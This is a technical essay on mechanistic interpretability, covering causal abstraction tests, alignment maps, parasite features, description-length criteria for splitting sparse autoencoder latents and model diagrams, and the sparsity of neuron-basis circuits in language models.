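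The algorithm with *S* makes no prediction about swapping the carry. To justify its extra detail, the finer algorithm must correctly predict the result of some intervention, such as this one, that the coarser algorithm does not cover. If no part of the network behaves like a carry, the finer algorithm fails the test, though the coarser one may still pass. Whenever the finer algorithm passes, the coarser one does too, because an abstraction of an abstraction is itself an abstraction. Several levels can therefore be correct at once, and the test does not rank them.

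Whether an explanation needs to include the carry depends on what it is meant to explain. The carry is conditionally irrelevant to the total, because it makes no further difference once *S* is fixed; 17 + 25 and 21 + 21 both equal 42. But it would help explain a damaged network's mistakes. Disabling the carry would change the answer to 17 + 25 to 32 and leave 14 + 21 correct, so the finer algorithm predicts errors of exactly ten, and only on sums that need a carry. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for such patterns of breakdown because they can reveal which algorithm a system uses.

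### Changing the coordinates

When a variable is spread over many neurons, researchers first apply an alignment map, a one-to-one function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap values in those coordinates and then convert the result back to activations. Distributed alignment search trains this map, usually a rotation, to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on hierarchical equality, they could not see the two intermediate results by inspecting the weights, but could find them with a learned rotation.

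A rotation can also isolate a variable that has no special role in the computation. Suppose an adder's only hidden layer copies *a*, *b* and *c* into three neurons, which the output neuron then adds. A rotation can replace the first two coordinates with $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. Swapping the first of these gives 12 for the original base and source, and the right answer for every other pair. The network therefore passes the test for computing *a* + *b* first. By the same argument, it passes for *b* + *c* and *a* + *c*, although it never forms any of these sums before the last step. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes more generally that the alignment between two causal models need not be unique.

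*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a related example with circuits that solve an equality task on four bits. One circuit checks whether the bits in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. Another checks the first pair, computes the final answer directly from all four bits, and copies that answer to the output. A one-to-one recoding turns the second circuit into the first. The recoding also changes what counts as a single intervention. Changing the first pair's result in the first circuit while holding the second pair's result fixed corresponds to changing both inner variables of the second circuit at once.

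Because of such cases, exact agreement between two models under interventions does not establish where the network represents each high-level variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) stresses. An alignment that assigns each variable a separate block of the network specifies a location, but only in the coordinates the researcher has chosen.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

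If rotations allow this much freedom, more flexible maps allow far more. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the alignment map, any network that solves a task passes the interchange test for any algorithm that solves it. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
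- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce any given output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild, but they can be questioned. Sutter and colleagues show that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, ignoring numerical rounding. The third can fail in theory, because the last step of some language models can never make certain tokens the most likely.

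The adder shows roughly why the result holds. If every input produces different activations in a layer, a flexible enough map can recognise (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) from their activations. After the swap, the map only has to convert the mixture into activations that make the network output 12. It can treat every combination as a separate case, so the map does the addition and the network only has to be able to output the answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

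They then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. One experiment used a small network with three layers of 16 neurons, which solved the hierarchical equality task more than 99 per cent of the time. With linear maps, interchange accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, as in earlier work. This suggested that the intermediate results were easier to find near the input. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Even on untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps exceeded 80 per cent accuracy.

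The second experiment used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The models had to name the recipient in a sentence that introduces two people and has one give something to the other. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. For the largest model, a map with eight layers reached nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

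A test that an untrained network can pass provides almost no evidence about what a trained network has learned. Researchers who allow any map can confirm whatever algorithm they like, but if they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly. There is growing evidence that networks encode some variables this way.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be found. For one algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the maps still being too weak. More importantly, when the training and test sentences shared no names, a map that had worked on the training names did badly on the new ones.

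### Restricting the maps

The most direct reply is to keep the maps linear. In the Pythia experiment, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only after full training, as one would hope from a test of learned structure. Sutter and colleagues accept that linear maps may be a good choice when researchers have reason to think the relevant features are linear, but they say they cannot turn the pattern into a formal argument. The linear maps' accuracy also sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy on the task. And it is circular to assume linear features in order to find out how a network encodes its features.

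Another approach limits how much a map can stretch its input. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines a network's representations with linear maps whose norm is at most 1, so they cannot lengthen any vector. Such a restriction prevents the map from turning a faint trace of a variable into a strong signal.

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that which mappings to allow between a network and a computation is best examined in connection with generalisation and prediction. This means looking at what a mapping predicts on new cases. They compare the problem with an older one in the philosophy of computation. Early accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states. Critics replied that almost any system would then implement almost any computation. David Chalmers answered by requiring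 the system's parts to have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise but does not settle which mappings to allow.

Testing a map on new names can show whether it captures how the model tracks the giver or has only memorised combinations of names, because only the first kind of map should work on names absent from its training data. Ordinary held-out data are too easy a test, since the non-linear maps did well on unseen examples that resembled their training data. The new cases have to differ from the training data in a way that shouldn't matter if the proposed algorithm is right.

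Even a linear map can make a model appear to use information that has no effect on its output. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with an English language model that correctly makes verbs agree in number with their subjects. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. A linear map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb, and make the subject's gender appear to determine whether the model uses "is" or "are".

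For example, suppose the extra neuron is at −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the verb direction is at −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". The base sentence has the state (−2, −1) and the source has (2, −1), since both subjects are singular. The map picks out the diagonal between the two axes. Replacing the base's position along that diagonal with the source's adds 2 to each coordinate, which gives (0, 1), and the model now writes "are". The two inputs differ only in the inert neuron, but the replacement carries that difference into the verb direction, which changes the output.

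This contrived case could be detected without any intervention, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman". It would be harder to detect a map that connected an unused trace of a feature to the output that the feature normally controls. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found parasite features in trained models, in a grammatical agreement task and in the addition of two-digit numbers, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful feature but not sufficient. A defender could reply, as Wu and colleagues did to an earlier illusion of this type, that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses directions the model normally ignores. That reply is reasonable if the aim is to control the model, but less convincing if the aim is to explain what the model does without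 intervention.

### One decomposition or many

Since several algorithms can pass, a network may not have a correct decomposition. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim as carving neural networks at their joints, an image from Plato that suggests a network has natural parts regardless of what anyone wants to explain. Williams and colleagues call this an unexamined assumption and also find it in other work, such as a 2024 review that refers to "ground truth network features". If SAEs of different sizes produce different latents, someone who assumes there is a single true set will conclude that it has not been found yet.

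Williams and colleagues favour explanatory pluralism. They describe nested levels in biology, and the adder is similar in that the single step "compute *S*" may contain units, tens and a carry. On their view, neither level is more real than the other, and researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

Nested levels are easy for pluralists to accept, because they are compatible. Rival groupings at the same level are harder. Suppose a network that adds *a*, *b* and *c* has a layer that stores only two numbers, *a* + *b* and *c*. The claim that this layer computes *b* + *c* first is wrong, whatever the researcher's aims, because no rotation of the layer yields that algorithm's predictions for every pair of inputs. So pluralists can reject some decompositions, provided they also say which maps are admissible. Otherwise, a non-linear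 map fitted to an untrained network would count as a success on the inputs used to fit it.

Pluralists find it harder to explain when a disagreement between decompositions is harmless. Williams and colleagues want to separate real empirical obstacles from artefacts of an explanatory scheme, and feature splitting could be either. Two dictionaries might describe the same computation at different levels, or one of them might divide it in a way that makes no difference to the network. Pluralism is compatible with both possibilities, and only further experiments can decide between them.

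Realists need a way to recognise a joint, and the two adders suggest testing which quantities can be swapped separately. In the network that copies its inputs, a researcher can change *a* alone to 4, so the base (1, 2, 3) gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. No rotation allows this in the second network's layer that stores only *a* + *b* and *c*, because *a* and *b* are no longer separate there. The second network therefore has a joint around *a* + *b* that the first one lacks. This is a fact about the networks, but it holds only for a particular layer and class of maps. The earlier layers still hold *a* and *b* separately, and a non-linear map might recover them from faint traces.

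Trying a finer grouping fits the advice of Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who recommend in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it against the levels just above and below. They argue that the latents of an SAE are not a unique decomposition, and that the evidence for them as mechanisms is compatible with other accounts of the parts. Neuroscientists have learned to compare levels in this way. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, information about a task can still be read from the remaining neurons together after researchers exclude every neuron that is individually selective for it, so a study of single neurons would have missed much of the organisation.

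Hu and colleagues also suggest looking for what stays the same across conditions. Some studies have found that a circuit's algorithm stays fairly consistent across training and model size while the components that carry it out change. Another found that individual latents varied between independently trained SAEs, while the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. A realist could take stability as evidence of a natural division, but in these studies the stable items are algorithms and subspaces, which are coarser than single latents.

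Stability is not conclusive either. Hu and colleagues warn that every such inference depends on the method of measurement, and SAEs trained with the same loss may agree because of that loss. Divisions that recur across many networks show what training tends to produce, but a single network may have a good natural division that no other network shares.

The choice of intervention can determine how many units an explanation needs, as in a mouse experiment that Hu and colleagues describe. Before a mouse makes a delayed movement, activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicts that movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. The two sides are partly redundant, and each can restore the other. Treating them as a single unit is enough to predict the movement of an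 undisturbed mouse, but explaining the recovery requires two units and the connection between them.

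## Description length as a rule for when to stop splitting

When the target is only whether a digit follows, the causal criteria don't favor the single number latent over separate latents for dates and percentages. The minimum description length (MDL) principle favors the single latent because, among explanations that are accurate enough, it selects the one that takes the fewest bits to transmit.

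### Two-part codes

Suppose someone wants to send a friend a long record of a pendulum's position. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, the equation of motion and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce the record. If the real pendulum strays a little from the equation, the sender can add corrections. This is a two-part code, in which the first part states a model and the second states whatever the model leaves open:

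$$L(\text{data}) = L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{model}).$$

Here $L$ is a length in bits. Adding detail to the model lengthens the first part and usually shortens the second. A detail is worth including only if it shortens the second part by more bits than it adds to the first.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), published a few months before the base64 study, applied this idea to features. It suggested defining them as the simplest factorisation of a network's activations into a dictionary and a sparse set of latent activations. A larger dictionary takes more information to write down, but the sparser latent activations it allows take less. The researchers tried this on artificial data with a known number of factors. When they plotted error against total information, the curve "bounced" at the dictionary size that matched the true number. They thought a similar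 bounce in real data would be significant evidence that there are real features to find.

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies the idea to SAEs. It imagines sending a network's activations to a friend. For each token, the sender transmits the SAE's latent activations, and the friend uses its decoder to approximately reconstruct the original activations. The sender also has to transmit the decoder, but only once, so the paper ignores the decoder's length when the dataset is large. An MDL-SAE is the SAE with the shortest code among those that meet a chosen tolerance. The tolerance can apply to the reconstruction error or to the change in the language model's loss when the reconstructions replace the real activations.

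To apply this to the number latent, suppose that it fires on one token in ten, and that half of those tokens are in dates and half in percentages. If a latent fires with probability $p$, an efficient code needs on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per token to report whether it fired. This quantity is the entropy of the latent. The single latent costs $H(0.1) = 0.469$ bits. The two narrower latents cost $2H(0.05) = 0.573$ bits, because the code now also reports which kind of number the token belongs to. If the explanation only has to predict whether a digit follows, that extra tenth of a bit buys nothing, and MDL favours the single latent.

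If the explanation also has to predict month names, the single latent is no longer accurate enough and is excluded from the comparison. The choice of what to explain therefore affects the result by changing which candidates fall within the tolerance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that someone also has to choose the metric that defines precision.

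### Why sparsity gives no stopping point

The usual SAE loss does not penalise dictionary size. The lowest achievable loss never rises as the dictionary grows, because a larger dictionary can match a smaller one by leaving its extra latents unused. In the number example, the split leaves L0 unchanged, because exactly one latent still fires on each numerical token. If separate directions for dates and percentages reduce the reconstruction error even slightly, the split lowers the loss.

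Sparsity can also reward a split that doesn't reduce the error, as with the "blue square" latent that fires in place of "blue" and "square". Its direction is the sum of the other two, so the reconstruction is no better, but L0 is lower.

The same thing happens with an L1 penalty, which is a penalty on the sum of the latent activations. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and of length 1, and the input contains one unit of each, the two latents incur a penalty of 2. A single latent of length 1 along the diagonal can represent the same input with a penalty of only √2 (about 1.41). *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows more generally that an L1 penalty favours extra directions even when the SAE already has a suitable basis. The paper proposes penalising groups of latents instead of individual ones.

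### Counting the bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues use a simple bound to show how dictionary size and sparsity trade off. To describe one active latent, the sender must identify it and give its activation. Picking one of $D$ latents takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and the activation takes $B$ bits, where $B$ depends on how finely the sender rounds it. With an average of $L_0$ active latents per token, the description length is

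$$DL \lesssim L_0(B + \log_2 D).$$

This is an upper bound because a cleverer code could do better, for instance by giving common latents shorter names.

They apply the bound to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with $B = 7$. An SAE for one of its layers has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on an average token, so it needs 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. They compare this with two extremes, sending all 768 of the layer's activations directly and using a one-hot code, in which exactly one latent is active at a time. The one-hot code's dictionary has an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257.

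| Code | Numbers sent per token | Dictionary size | Published length, in bits per token | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 | Lossy, with 93% of variance explained |
| Raw activations | 768 | None | 5,376 | Exact, apart from rounding |
| One-hot code | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 | Exact, apart from rounding |

Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE discards some information and the other two codes do not. Picking an entry from the one-hot dictionary takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits, so the bound on the one-hot code's length should be 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues' published figure is 7 × 1,999, which suggests that they multiplied the two terms instead of adding them. With the corrected figure, the SAE is still the shortest, but the one-hot code becomes shorter than the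 raw activations.

Leaving the decoder out of the description length causes a more serious problem. Suppose a dictionary stores every activation in a dataset of a billion tokens. Identifying one entry takes just 30 bits, compared with the SAE's 1,405, so a dictionary that memorises the data scores much better than one that captures its structure. Counting the decoder removes this advantage, because each stored activation takes 5,376 bits to write down, as many as sending it directly. The ordinary SAE's decoder takes about 134 million bits, or only 0.13 bits per token over the same dataset. The decoder can therefore be ignored when the dictionary is much smaller than the dataset, but not when the dictionary grows with the data.

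For dictionaries of ordinary size, the bound does provide a stopping rule. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to the index of every active latent. Growing the GPT-2 SAE to 50,000 latents would shorten the description only if the SAE reached the same error with 62 or fewer active latents. A reduction from 65 to 64 would improve sparsity but still leave a longer description.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the approach on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity, and kept those that reached a mean squared error of about 0.015 on test images. They then rounded the activations as coarsely as they could without noticeably increasing the error, which left about 5 bits for each nonzero activation. They added up the entropies of all the latents and picked the SAE with the smallest total.

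The shortest code came from an SAE whose latents resembled pen strokes, each of which could belong to several digits. Narrower SAEs with more active latents found small fragments and dots, and their codes were longer because they included more activations. Wider and sparser SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits copied from the training images. Their codes were also longer, because identifying the active latent among so many took more bits.

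Strokes are a sensible way to divide handwriting, and Ayonrinde and colleagues didn't train the SAEs specifically to find them. But they trained the SAEs on the images, not on the activations of a network that recognizes digits, so the result shows that minimizing description length yielded reusable parts of the data, not that a network uses those parts. They also judged the latents by inspecting samples rather than having people rate them. They compare the minimum to Anthropic's bounce, though here nobody knew the right number of latents in advance. A minimum between the extremes is also unsurprising when one part of the description length falls as another rises.

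### Two latents or three

The clearest case for MDL over sparsity involves two features, $A$ and $B$, each present or absent. One SAE has a latent for each feature and activates both when both features are present. Another has three latents that never fire together, for $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both. The two SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well. The second is sparser if the features ever occur together, because it lowers L0 from $P(A) + P(B)$ to $P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$.

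Suppose "blue" and "square" are each present on 10 per cent of inputs. If they are independent, blue squares make up 1 per cent of inputs. Encoding the two latents takes $2H(0.1) = 0.938$ bits per input. Splitting off a third latent for blue squares leaves "blue but not square" and "square but not blue" on 9 per cent of inputs each, so encoding all three takes $2H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.954$ bits. L0 falls from 0.20 to 0.19, but the description gets slightly longer, so under MDL the split should not be made.

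Now suppose that blue squares make up 9 per cent of inputs, so nine out of ten blue inputs are square. The original pair still takes 0.938 bits, because each latent fires as often as before. The three-latent version takes only $2H(0.01) + H(0.09) = 0.598$ bits, so the split is better under MDL. With these base rates, the two versions have equal description lengths when blue squares make up about 2.5 per cent of inputs, which is 2.5 times the rate expected by chance.

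These lengths depend on encoding each latent separately and adding up the code lengths. A joint code would assign one code word to each combination of latents. Under that code, the two SAEs would have the same description length, because both distinguish the same four cases (neither feature, only the first, only the second, and both).

| Version and code | Blue squares on 1% of inputs | Blue squares on 9% of inputs |
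|---|---|---|
| Two latents, encoded separately | 0.938 bits | 0.938 bits |
| Three latents, encoded separately | 0.954 bits | 0.598 bits |
| Either version, encoded jointly | 0.938 bits | 0.595 bits |

Ayonrinde and colleagues have a reason for encoding latents separately. They want SAEs to satisfy what they call independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several latents together is the sum of their individual explanations:

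$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $e$ gives its explanation. A person who understands "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" also understands "big blue bouncy ball". Without this property, someone might have to study latents in combination, and a dictionary of 25,000 latents has more than 300 million pairs.

A longer online version of *Interpretability as Compression* adds that a powerful non-linear decoder might compress the activations further but would probably make individual latents unreadable, since the meaning of one could depend on all the others. It therefore excludes such decoders, however short their codes, but allows hierarchical dictionaries, in which a latent for "bird" can fire only if the latent for "animal" does.

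Independent additivity is a reasonable requirement, but it changes what the rule measures. The latents' separate code lengths always add up to the length of the joint code plus a penalty for statistical dependence between the latents. In this example, the joint length is the same for both SAEs, so MDL selects the one whose latents are closer to being statistically independent. The original two latents have no penalty when blue and square are independent. When blue and square usually occur together, the original pair is highly redundant and the three-latent version is much less so.

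Choosing splits by minimum description length (MDL) may produce latents that don't match how the network uses the features. Suppose that nine out of ten blue things are square, but the network responds to blue and square separately and simply adds the effects. MDL would favor a latent for blue squares, even though interventions would show that the combination has no effect beyond those of its two parts. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe a split as undesirable when it only recombines existing directions and desirable when it adds a natural concept that the SAE hadn't yet represented well. By that standard, the blue-square latent looks undesirable because its direction is only the sum of the blue and square directions, yet their rule allows it when the features are strongly correlated.

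*DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated interpretation fails, uses the term "incoherent splitting" for cases where the boundary between two latents is arbitrary. Each latent looks as if it has a single meaning, so reading or scoring them one at a time misses the problem. Splitting base64 tokens by odd and even position would be an example. Counting bits helps because two latents with the same direction take more bits to transmit than one and don't improve the reconstruction.

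Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, go further and say that replacing sparsity with description length in SAEs avoided undesired splits, provided a principled way to choose dictionary size, and ensured a unique explanation. The two-feature case and the MNIST experiment give some support to the first two claims, but neither shows that the shortest dictionary is unique. They acknowledge that how to ensure latents are causally relevant to the model's later behaviour is still an open question.

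It also lists three measures of simplicity that can rank explanations differently. Parsimony counts the entities in an explanation, conciseness counts its bits, and Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Sparsity is a form of parsimony, and MDL-SAEs use conciseness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't claim to know which measure is right for interpretability.

### Splitting a whole model

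*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies MDL to the structure of a model instead of its activations. It represents the model as a diagram in which boxes perform computations and wires carry the results between them. A box can be a neuron, an attention head or an entire network. Splitting a box may make each computation simpler, but it adds boxes and wires to the diagram.

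They divide the cost of an explanation into two parts. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the computation inside each box. Interpretation complexity is the cost of translating those computations into terms that a person understands. For a model $M$ with diagram $D$ and boxes $f$, the total is

$$L(M) = \underbrace{L(D) + \sum_f L(f)}_{\text{representation, } L^{\text{rep}}} + \underbrace{L^{\text{int}}(M)}_{\text{interpretation}}.$$

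An explanation of a part must also be accurate enough for a reader to reconstruct what the part does, within a chosen tolerance. Otherwise one could explain every part as "a mathematical function", which is short and true but useless because it doesn't tell the reader which function the part computes.

A refinement reorganises the diagram without changing what the model computes, or changes it by no more than a set tolerance. It is compressive if it does not increase representation complexity. Gauderis and colleagues then give a parsimony criterion for deciding whether a compressive refinement from $M$ to $M'$ improves the explanation:

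$$L^{\text{rep}}(M) - L^{\text{rep}}(M') \ge L^{\text{int}}(M') - L^{\text{int}}(M).$$

The bits saved by the simpler structure must equal or exceed any increase in the difficulty of interpreting the boxes. This criterion follows from comparing the two totals, so it can't settle a dispute about how to measure either part of a total. Each total is also only an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation, so a smaller total for one model doesn't guarantee that its shortest explanation is shorter.

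The worked example is a linear classifier that takes 64 numbers and produces scores for two animals and two colours. Each parameter takes 8 bits to describe, and each box or wire takes 16. The simplest version is one box whose 256 parameters connect every input to every output. A second version sends 32 of the inputs through a shared box, whose four outputs go to both an animal box and a colour box. The colour box also receives the other 32 inputs directly. A third version removes the connection from the shared box to the colour box.

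| Version | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Representation complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 3 | 256 | 48 + 2,048 = 2,096 bits |
| Shared box feeding both outputs | 10 | 208 | 160 + 1,664 = 1,824 bits |
| Colour separated from animal | 9 | 200 | 144 + 1,600 = 1,744 bits |

The first split adds 112 bits to describe the boxes and wires but removes 384 bits of parameters. Separating the colour box then reduces both. Gauderis and colleagues say this last step doesn't make the model harder to interpret, which is plausible because a reader can now understand colour without studying the animal pathway. They conclude that the third version is the most concise explanation of the three.

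By the same measure, however, the third version has one box too many. The formerly shared box now feeds only the animal box, and both are linear, so a single box can replace them. This cuts their combined 136 parameters to 64. The network then has seven boxes and wires and 128 parameters, for a total of 112 + 1,024 = 1,136 bits. Undoing a split can therefore shorten the description, as making one can.

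Whether researchers should make that merger depends on what they want the explanation to preserve. The output is the same, but the merged diagram no longer shows the four intermediate values the original network computed. To explain the effect of damaging one of those values, researchers would need to keep the two boxes separate. Gauderis and colleagues classify interpretability methods by how closely a refinement must follow the original parts.

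| Class | Example | What the new parts must match | What the explanation can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | Saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an input | There are no new parts | Two models that compute the same function by different mechanisms |
| Architectural | Attention heads | The network's own parts, left as they are | Units that cross the boundaries between parts or lie inside one |
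| Piecewise | Transcoders, sparse networks that imitate one component | Each original part separately, within a tolerance | Regularities that span several parts |
| Global | Attribution graphs, which trace influences through the model | Only the behaviour of the whole model, within a tolerance | The role of a particular original component |
| Intrinsic | Weight-sparse transformers, trained to have few nonzero weights | Nothing, because researchers study the new model directly | The workings of any existing model |

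The merger in the classifier is a global refinement. A piecewise method could not make this merger because it has to match the two boxes one at a time. Global methods have more freedom to find short descriptions, but their parts are harder to locate in the original network. Methods that decompose a network's weights face the same trade-off.

### Bits and human understanding

Gauderis and colleagues call their encoding of the classifier naive and say that the exact constants matter less than which version is shorter. But changing the constants can change which version is shorter. If each box or wire took more than about 75 bits to encode instead of 16, the single box would have the shortest description of the three published versions. The merged version would stay shorter than the single box until each box or wire required 256 bits. Researchers could report such ranges to show how much a recommended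 split depends on an arbitrary choice of code.

How hard a diagram is for a person to understand is not arbitrary, but neither paper measures it. The single box scores better than the separated version once an extra box counts for more than roughly nine extra parameters, and it isn't clear whether a person would find the box harder to understand than the parameters. The answer probably depends on what the box does. Gauderis and colleagues note that a refinement can make the structure shorter but the parts harder to understand, for example by swapping components that align linearly with human concepts for ones that do not. They say that interpretation complexity varies between people and has been explored less than representation complexity.

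Compression can make something less intelligible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a zip file doesn't obviously provide more understanding than the file it was made from, so they count only some compressions as explanations. They add that the best explanation depends on what concepts a person already has and what they want to do. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about its behaviour might require much more detail. No single code length could reflect both needs unless the tolerance changed too.

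The hope that shorter descriptions will be easier to understand relies on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. Its weak form holds that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of systems like neural networks, at least within some class of complexity. They say that they offer no argument for it. They worry that a network may use "alien concepts", which affect its behaviour but which people can't translate into their own terms. If such concepts are common, a decomposition could be compact and accurate but still made up of parts that nobody understands.

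Gauderis and colleagues reply that their formal results do not assume the conjecture. They suggest building the conjecture into the code by giving shorter descriptions to structures that researchers expect to be interpretable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They call a code comonotonic if decreasing representation complexity never increases interpretation complexity. Under such a code, any compressive refinement meets the parsimony criterion.

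The guarantee is valid, but researchers would need to know in advance which structures are easier to understand, which is the information they were missing. If they guess wrong, they could find a refinement that is shorter in their code but harder for people to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues argue that if a model has no simpler interpretation, researchers will discover this when they fail to find a compressive refinement. That inference holds only if code length tracks human difficulty and the search would have found a shorter description if one existed.

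They suggest that readers who don't want to assert explanatory optimism as a belief treat it as a hope. A code designed for interpretable structure would then work well if such structure exists, and would only be longer than necessary if it doesn't. This approach doesn't protect against choosing a decomposition that people misunderstand.

They also address the risk that a diagram will end up with too many boxes to manage. They cite a theorem that any efficiently computable function can be built from a polynomial number of simpler functions, each with only a few inputs. This rules out exponential growth in the number of parts, but a polynomial number can still be far too many for a person to follow. The theorem also doesn't establish that a trained network computes the function using those parts.

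Gauderis and colleagues accept that ordinary complexity measures are a poor model of human readers, because these measures assume unlimited computing power. A pattern may have a very short description and still take a person years to discover or use. They point to epiplexity, a recent measure of the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract, as a possible improvement. Researchers would still need experiments with people to find out whether the decompositions that score best on it are the ones people can use.

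## Splitting neurons, attention heads and weights

Neurons, attention heads and weight matrices are part of a transformer's design, so researchers can find them without training a dictionary. Splitting them into finer units requires extra description, which is justified only if the explanation improves. Whether it improves depends on which of the three is split, and on whether researchers measure how readable the parts are or how few of them reproduce the network's behaviour.

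### Neurons and latents in circuits

In blinded ratings, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that a person could describe what activates a latent much more easily than what activates a neuron. The ratings did not measure how many units it takes to explain a particular behaviour.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the second quantity in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with about 459,000 MLP neurons. A circuit is a subset of a network's units that accounts for the network's behaviour on a task. All four of their tasks test whether the model makes a verb agree with its subject.

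| Where the verb comes | Sentence and verb | Changed sentence and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the subject | The parents / are | The parent / is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers / like | The athlete that the manager / likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like / does | The athletes that the managers like / do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars / have | The secretary near the cars / has |

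For each task, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose a circuit and 40 others to test it. The quantity to explain, $m$, is how much the model prefers the correct verb to the other one, measured in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. To test a circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and computed

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

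where $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit set to its average. Suppose the intact model prefers "are" by 4 logits, and the preference vanishes when every unit is at its average. A circuit that keeps a preference of 3.6 logits has a faithfulness of 0.9. A second score, completeness, comes from disabling the circuit and leaving everything else alone. It should be close to 0, because a preference that survives must depend on units the circuit has missed.

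About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, averaged over the four tasks. That figure counts a neuron twice if it matters at two token positions. Circuits made of SAE latents were about the same size, so replacing neurons with latents did not reduce the number of units needed for verb agreement.

Earlier work found a large advantage for latents over neurons, which Arora and colleagues trace to two choices of method. The first was to treat the coordinates of an MLP's output as its neurons. An MLP computes a list of hidden activations, applies a non-linear function to each one separately, and multiplies the result by a matrix to produce its output. The non-linear function gives each hidden neuron a special status, but the matrix mixes the neurons together, so a single output coordinate has no such status. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller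 than circuits of output coordinates.

The other choice was how to rank the units. A common method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in steps from its value on the changed sentence to its value on the original, and averages the estimated effect on the output. With this ranking, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of latents. An alternative, RelP, holds the non-linear parts of the network at their current values, so it can estimate every unit's contribution in one backward pass. Ranking with RelP removed the remaining difference in size. The final tests used the original model, so RelP's approximations affected only which units went into the circuit.

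The experiment gave similar results on Google's Gemma 2 models. For the smaller model, Arora and colleagues compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and found that dictionary size did not significantly affect circuit size. Larger dictionaries can contain narrower latents, but here they did not reduce the number of latents needed to explain the behaviour.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand. For example, one neuron in layer 19 takes negative values on plural subjects in English and positive values on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Arora and colleagues use automatic descriptions that treat each neuron's positive and negative values separately, which in effect splits the neuron by sign.

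The connections are also much less sparse than the neurons. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and needed about 100,000 connections between those neurons to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness. A person could perhaps study 200 neurons one at a time, but not 100,000 connections.

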